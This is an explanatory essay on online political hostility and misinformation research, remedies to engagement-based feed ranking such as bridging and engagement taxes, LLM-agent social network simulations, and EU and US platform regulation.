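In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) found that people who were hostile online were mostly seeking status and were just as hostile offline. Their eight studies, with 8,434 participants, gave little support to the popular explanation that people who would behave decently face to face turn nasty behind a screen.

*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, people who said they were hostile online also said they were hostile offline. Respondents reported more online hostility in less democratic and more unequal countries, with Turkey at the top and Sweden well below average. Platforms that operate in both countries can't easily explain that difference. The answers are self-reported, and correlations between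 countries can't show that inequality causes hostility, but the findings suggest that a good deal of online hostility begins outside the platforms.

In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter in the United States during 2020. The most hostile networks magnified these events, but the events also drew in users who had not been inclined to hostility, so personality doesn't fully explain the shifts.

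These studies are strong evidence against the claim that feeds turn kind people cruel, but weaker evidence against the argument about false pictures of others, which requires only that hostile people become more visible. Bor and Petersen also found initial evidence that online discussion feels worse partly because more people can see what hostile people do. A man who insults people at dinner upsets eight guests, but if a feed spreads the insult, thousands of people may conclude that members of his political party talk this way.

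*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that most people rarely see the worst material. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, a figure newspapers often repeated, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Around that election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites, and in late 2020 about 6% of YouTube users accounted for 80% of exposure to extremist channels. David Rothschild, one of the researchers, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that people who go to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

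That is a convincing case against the idea that extremist videos and fake news have corrupted the average user, though Scientific American describes a commentary in *Nature* that called misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. But Budak and colleagues deliberately left out other possible harms, including the effects of divisive content on polarisation and of sensational content on trust. Ordinary partisan hostility is much more common than extremism. Nearly half of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked in 2023 were hostile to the other side, and most came from people who wouldn't be considered extremists.

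Budak and colleagues also mention that Americans think 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. If that estimate is far too high, as the exposure figures suggest, exaggerated warnings about fake news may be making people distrust accurate news.

### Earlier alarms about new media

People have worried about nearly every new medium. In the eighteenth century, critics feared that novels would corrupt young women and that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* would drive young men to suicide. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told US senators that comic books were turning children into delinquents, and publishers responded with a strict code that banned most horror comics. Nearly sixty years later, the historian Carol Tilley found from Wertham's files that he had altered and exaggerated the evidence.

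Fears about AI-powered misinformation may be another case of exaggerated alarm. In 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked it as the most severe global threat over the next two years, ahead of war. The Cato Institute's *Misleading panic over misinformation* cites this judgement as an example of alarmism. The two years ended in January 2026, and it would be hard to argue that misinformation did more harm in that time than the wars in Ukraine and Sudan.

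This history is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it can't settle the matter, because some alarms about new media would have been justified. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill their Tutsi neighbours. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and bad reception and attributed about a tenth of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. People also remember foolish panics better than sensible worries. Critics of the gossip columns that Warren and Brandeis condemned, for example, are rarely mocked, because it is hard to tell whether they were wrong.

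### When breaking norms does good

Reformers often have to offend people. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 57% of Americans said that sit-ins and other demonstrations would hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South, and only 28% said they would help. A platform that ranked posts by how acceptable most Americans found them at the time would have shown the civil rights movement's posts to few people.

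The research on perceived norms strengthens this objection. When people wrongly believe that a bad norm has wide support, someone who breaks it in public helps correct the mistake. A white Southerner who spoke against segregation in 1968 may have shown neighbours with private doubts that others shared them. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, where many people may have opposed the regime while believing that others supported it. The process that made Pittsburgh residents readier to show hostility to immigrants could equally help people speak up against a dictatorship.

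It matters which norms people break and whether they offer anything to replace them. But a system that ranks posts by predicted replies treats a sit-in and a racist prank alike if both start an argument.

Escalation could still be bad for reformers. Protest gets attention partly because it differs from what people are used to, and in the earlier drift example, an audience used to provocation barely noticed even the strongest content. A campaign against a real injustice would have to compete with thousands of people paid to be outrageous, and viewers might reasonably take it for another provocation.

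## Which changes to ranking and law could stop escalation

Escalation needs all four of its conditions at once, so removing any one of them would stop it. Most proposals target the reward for provocation, because a company can change a ranking formula quickly, while nobody knows how to keep an audience from getting used to provocative posts. Weakening the reward would also reduce the constant bias toward provocative posts, so it could be worth doing even if escalation turns out to be rare.

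### Weakening the reward

Zuckerberg's remedy in 2018 was to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to breaking the rules. For this to work, the loss of viewers has to outweigh the extra engagement. If a post just inside the rules draws twice as many reactions per viewer as a milder one, Facebook has to show it to fewer than half as many people before its author would do better with the milder version. The reduction also has to be gradual, because if it began abruptly at 70 on the 0 to 100 scale, people would aim for 69. Finally, the company has to keep the policy in place, but the Nexus Project reports that Meta has stopped similar demotions.

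A platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see, so it would not have to decide which posts are bad. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, wants regulators to require something similar, with feeds based on preferences users have expressly signalled. But in the audit of Twitter, re-sorting tweets this way mainly removed tweets from the other side and left about as much hostility toward the reader's opponents. A politician who attacks the other party in front of loyal supporters would therefore have little reason to stop.

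Another approach limits how much of the feed a few people can fill, regardless of what their posts say. In the earlier example, 10 partisans wrote half of the 180 political posts in a week. If the feed gave each of the 100 users equal space, the partisans would fill a tenth of it. In the Bluesky experiment around the 2024 election, William Brady and colleagues also tested a feed that reduced the influence of politically extreme users. According to Kellogg Insight, people with this feed saw less toxic, political and moral-emotional content than people with the engagement-based one, and said they enjoyed the platform more.

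This remedy might also affect the second condition, because it changes what people believe about each other. Users of the engagement-based feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other political side. However, they underestimated their network's tolerance of toxic language, despite seeing more of it. Brady suspects this is because toxic posts often attract public criticism. If so, a toxic feed can make toxicity look less acceptable, whereas escalation through perceived norms requires it to look more acceptable.

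Limiting extreme users has a drawback that the experiment did not measure. Abolitionists were politically extreme in the 1830s, and a feed that limited people whose views were far from the average would have limited abolitionists along with their worst opponents.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people who usually disagree with each other approve of. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, while 40% of each party like another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, at 45% against 40%. A bridging system might instead rank each post by its approval in the party that likes it less, which would put the second post ahead, at 40% against 10%. The author of the first post could not improve its ranking by appealing to more Democrats.

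Community Notes, which X uses to attach users' corrections to misleading posts, does something similar without asking anybody's party. Its software fits an equation to people's ratings of the notes:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers the viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings, and its helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note to everyone only if that score is high.

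Somebody has to decide which division the system should bridge. A post attacking the Rohingya might have pleased supporters of rival parties in Myanmar, so a system that bridged those parties would then have promoted it. Bridging can also hold back a good cause that one side dislikes. In 1961, a post supporting the sit-ins would probably have failed the test among white Southerners.

### A six-month test on three platforms

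The largest experiment on these ideas is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, and judges chose three. The researchers added two of their own, which used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Jigsaw partly funded the tests of those two. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own. A browser extension applied the new rankings to people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds between September 2024 and February 2025.

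| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Small fall, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Small fall, not significant |
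| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | Small fall, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Diverse Approval comes closest to bridging in the strict sense, although it used predicted approval rather than real votes. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both, and the software favoured posts whose lower score was high. The researchers did not systematically check those scores against real people's opinions, so the weak result may be due more to the scoring than to bridging.

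Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, which narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points out of 100. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports it.

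The polarisation result is encouraging but not very firm. Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one looking significant at the 5% level. The polarisation result was significant at that level but not at the 1% level. In its favour, all five estimates are in the same direction, and the size is in line with Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day experiment on X. The 2020 Facebook experiments could have missed an effect of about this size, so their null results don't contradict it.

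People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. This result did pass the stricter level. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline, perhaps because news can be depressing and both could push out posts that people valued. The ranking that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

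The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing every feed might have a larger effect. More importantly for escalation, politicians and creators kept posting to suit the platforms' ordinary rankings. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would adapt if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. This is plausible because people learn to post whatever earns likes, but the experiment could not test it.

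### What it would cost a platform

Average daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The Facebook figure covers only desktop use, and a change on phones might reduce use more.

The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not keeping users on the platform for as long as it could. A company in that position could gain from making its feed less divisive. But Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X. Users in Brady's study said they preferred the less extreme feed, and moving hostile posts in Piccardi's experiment had no significant effect on time spent. These results make it hard to argue that a platform needs divisive content to survive.

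Stray and colleagues measured time rather than revenue and didn't move the advertisements, so their results don't show that a platform would profit from giving up engagement-based ranking. Losses too small for an experiment of this size to detect also matter to a company with a billion users, and its managers may be reluctant to give up even 22 seconds per user for a benefit that goes to the country as a whole.

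### Taxing likes and shares

An engagement tax would make the platform pay for some of the harm. In the model by Germano and colleagues, the platform chooses η, the number of clicks that one like or share counts for in the ranking. With a tax of τ (tau) on each like or share, its profit is:

profit = engagement(η) − τ × likes and shares(η)

Engagement here means clicks plus likes and shares. A higher η raises both engagement and the tax bill. The platform stops increasing η when the next increase would add as much tax as engagement, so a higher tax leads it to choose a lower η. In the model, a lower η reduces polarisation and misinformation.

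Suppose that a high η brings 100 clicks and 40 likes and shares, a low η brings 100 clicks and 30 likes and shares, and each click, like or share is worth 1 to the platform. Without a tax, the high setting earns more, 140 against 130. With a tax of 0.5 on each like or share, it still earns more, 120 against 115. With a tax of 1.5, it earns less, 80 against 85. In this invented example, the low setting becomes more profitable only when the tax exceeds the value of a like or share to the platform, so a government would need to know roughly what that value is. If a high η also reduced clicks, a smaller tax would be enough.

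The tax leaves the platform free to design its own formula, and nobody has to decide which posts are false. But it should not apply to every subject. Extreme users are especially keen to share political news, but probably not entertainment. When moderates and extremists are equally likely to share, a higher η in the model makes the feed more accurate and less polarised, so a tax would do harm. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest taxing only subjects such as politics and health. They also warn that a company might respond by personalising its rankings more, which also raises polarisation.

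A tax on likes and shares would not cover replies, which may be the main problem on X. It would also not cover watch time, so a video app could give likes no weight and still promote whatever keeps people watching.

### A network of AI users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) doubt that better ranking would be enough. They simulated a social network with 500 AI users, whose ages, politics and interests came from an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, a language model decided what each user would post and repost, and whom they would follow.

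About 92% of follows ended up between users of the same party. The top 10% of users had at least three quarters of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

They then tried six remedies, in deliberately strong forms:

| Remedy | Result |
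|---|---|
| Chronological order | Attention spread much more evenly, but extreme users gained influence |
| Showing less-reposted posts first | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Boosting the other party's posts | Little change |
| Bridging, by the qualities of the post | Extreme users lost influence and follows within a party fell to about 87%, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
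| Hiding follower and repost counts | Little change, apart from more following and reposting |
| Hiding biographies | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". But their basic network had some of both, because half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow, chosen by how often others had reposted them. Only the chronological version removed this selection. The parties stayed just as separate in that version and extreme users did even better, which supports the conclusion. However, the most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, so much of the inequality in followers depended on the ranking.

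The simulation also can't show escalation, because the AI users kept the same personalities throughout and the study measured who gained followers, not whether posts became more extreme.

It is harder to judge how far to trust AI users. The basic results held up with two other language models, but *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that trivial design choices can change the outcome of such simulations. In one experiment, AI players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Rewriting their instructions as a bulleted list, with the same meaning, lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and by about 1 point in another. In a simulated social network, showing users ten posts at a time instead of five made them interact more with their own side.

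AI users may also be too well behaved for a study of how toxic behaviour spreads. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that they have difficulty reproducing such behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg's own review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), calls poor validation a key weakness.

Some simulations match human results. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, added news to the feeds of nearly 14,000 AI users, who then engaged with news more, as people had in an earlier experiment. Moving two news posts to the top of a 40-post feed raised news to 41% of the users' actions, from 8% when the same number of posts appeared at random positions. The researchers had no human experiment to check this second result against, and they recommend using simulations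 to choose what to test on people, not to replace those tests.

In studies of real people, chronological feeds have mostly been less hostile than ranked ones, contrary to what the simulation would suggest. However, those people had built their networks under years of ranking, and researchers can't easily observe a whole network forming from nothing in an experiment. Larooij and Törnberg's idea that reposting shapes whom people follow, and so what they see later, is worth testing on real users. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X already showed that ranking can have lasting effects through the accounts people follow.

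### Duties in the European Union

A law could supply the brake that is missing in the fourth condition, since a company can loosen its own rules whenever it likes. The EU's Digital Services Act goes furthest. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and users' well-being. Article 34 contains this duty, and Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, but they can keep the profiled one as the default.

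The European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, brought several cases about design in 2026. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Act. In July it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). On 6 November it added that TikTok had failed to deal properly with "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation and body image.

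*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the November finding their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The company can still respond to the evidence, and it calls the Commission's statements fundamentally inaccurate. The case may also end without a fine. In December 2025, the Commission closed the advertising part of its TikTok investigation by accepting binding commitments.

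These cases concern mental health, and so do the remedies. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* reports that in February the Commission wanted TikTok to end infinite scroll, implement effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender. The first two would probably reduce how long people watch without changing which videos the recommender favours. Only the third could affect the reward for provocation. To aim it at political hostility, the Commission would have to bring a case about public debate, which the Act allows.

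Dittmer thinks the Act's weakness is slow enforcement that starts from the companies' own risk reports, which leaves regulators to prove that something is wrong. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. Two proposed laws, the EU Kids Act and the Digital Fairness Act, could set some of these standards. Meanwhile, a majority of EU governments have turned to social media bans for teenagers, which would leave adults' feeds unchanged.

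### Trials and free speech in the United States

US federal law shields platforms from most claims about users' posts, so American plaintiffs have made progress by suing over how apps work instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. That month a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about children's safety. Dittmer writes that the cases against Meta and TikTok have revived campaigners' hopes after years of deadlock in Congress.

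It would be much harder to win such a case over escalation. A jury can hear from one young woman and her doctors about what an app did to her, but if millions of people come to think slightly worse of their neighbours, none of them can show a similar injury.

States have also passed laws about design. A 2024 California law restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while a legal challenge continued, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default. New York has a similar law.

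The First Amendment limits all of these measures for adults. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. Courts would probably strike down a law that ordered X to promote posts both parties like, because the government would be telling a publisher what to promote. The political version of the engagement tax would also be legally vulnerable. In 1987 the Court struck down an Arkansas tax that covered general magazines but exempted religious and sports ones, because the tax depended on what a magazine was about.

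The justices said they were not ruling on feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online. A platform that gives people whatever they react to, with no standards of its own, might therefore have a weaker claim to be expressing anything. No one can be sure until the Court decides such a case, and most feeds mix predicted engagement with some rules about content. Laws that require companies to publish ranking data, or to let users choose another feed, are probably legally safer than laws that dictate the order of posts.

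### Which remedies would reach AI generators

Labelling is the most common legal response to AI content. China has required labels since September 2025. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is scheduled to require people who publish deepfakes to disclose them and companies to make AI output detectable by machine, with extra time for some existing systems. A label shows viewers that software made a video, but not that the software learned from many earlier clicks what would hold their attention. Labelling also doesn't change what the software learns next.

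Changing how the feed is ranked may not change what an AI generator learns. ByteDance trained its advertising generator on videos that TikTok had shown to users at random, outside the usual ranking. If TikTok had switched its main feed to bridging-based ranking just beforehand, the generator would still have learned the same things about what people click on. A tax on likes and shares would not have changed its training either, because it learned from clicks.

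A more direct remedy is to change the generator's reward. A company could subtract points when a video appeals to one group and repels another, as Kuaishou already does for poor picture quality. This might reduce clicks only slightly, since ByteDance's expected clicks fell very little when it added human standards to its generator's reward.

The Digital Services Act could push the largest platforms in this direction. It requires them to assess risks, including those from their algorithms and advertising systems, and to do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In the United States, a platform might lose its legal protection for a video that its own model made, because that protection covers material somebody else provides. Courts have not yet settled how this applies to generative AI.

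Neither rule does much about an independent operator who trains a downloadable model to maximise views and posts the results from a hundred accounts. Petter Törnberg told Ars Technica that people already use AI in this way to earn money on platforms such as X, and he expects such content to take over as models improve (reported in Tangermann, 2025, *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*). But independent operators depend on the platform for an audience. If X showed rage bait to fewer people, a model trained to maximise views would learn to make less of it, so changes to ranking could work better against outsiders than against the platforms' own generators.
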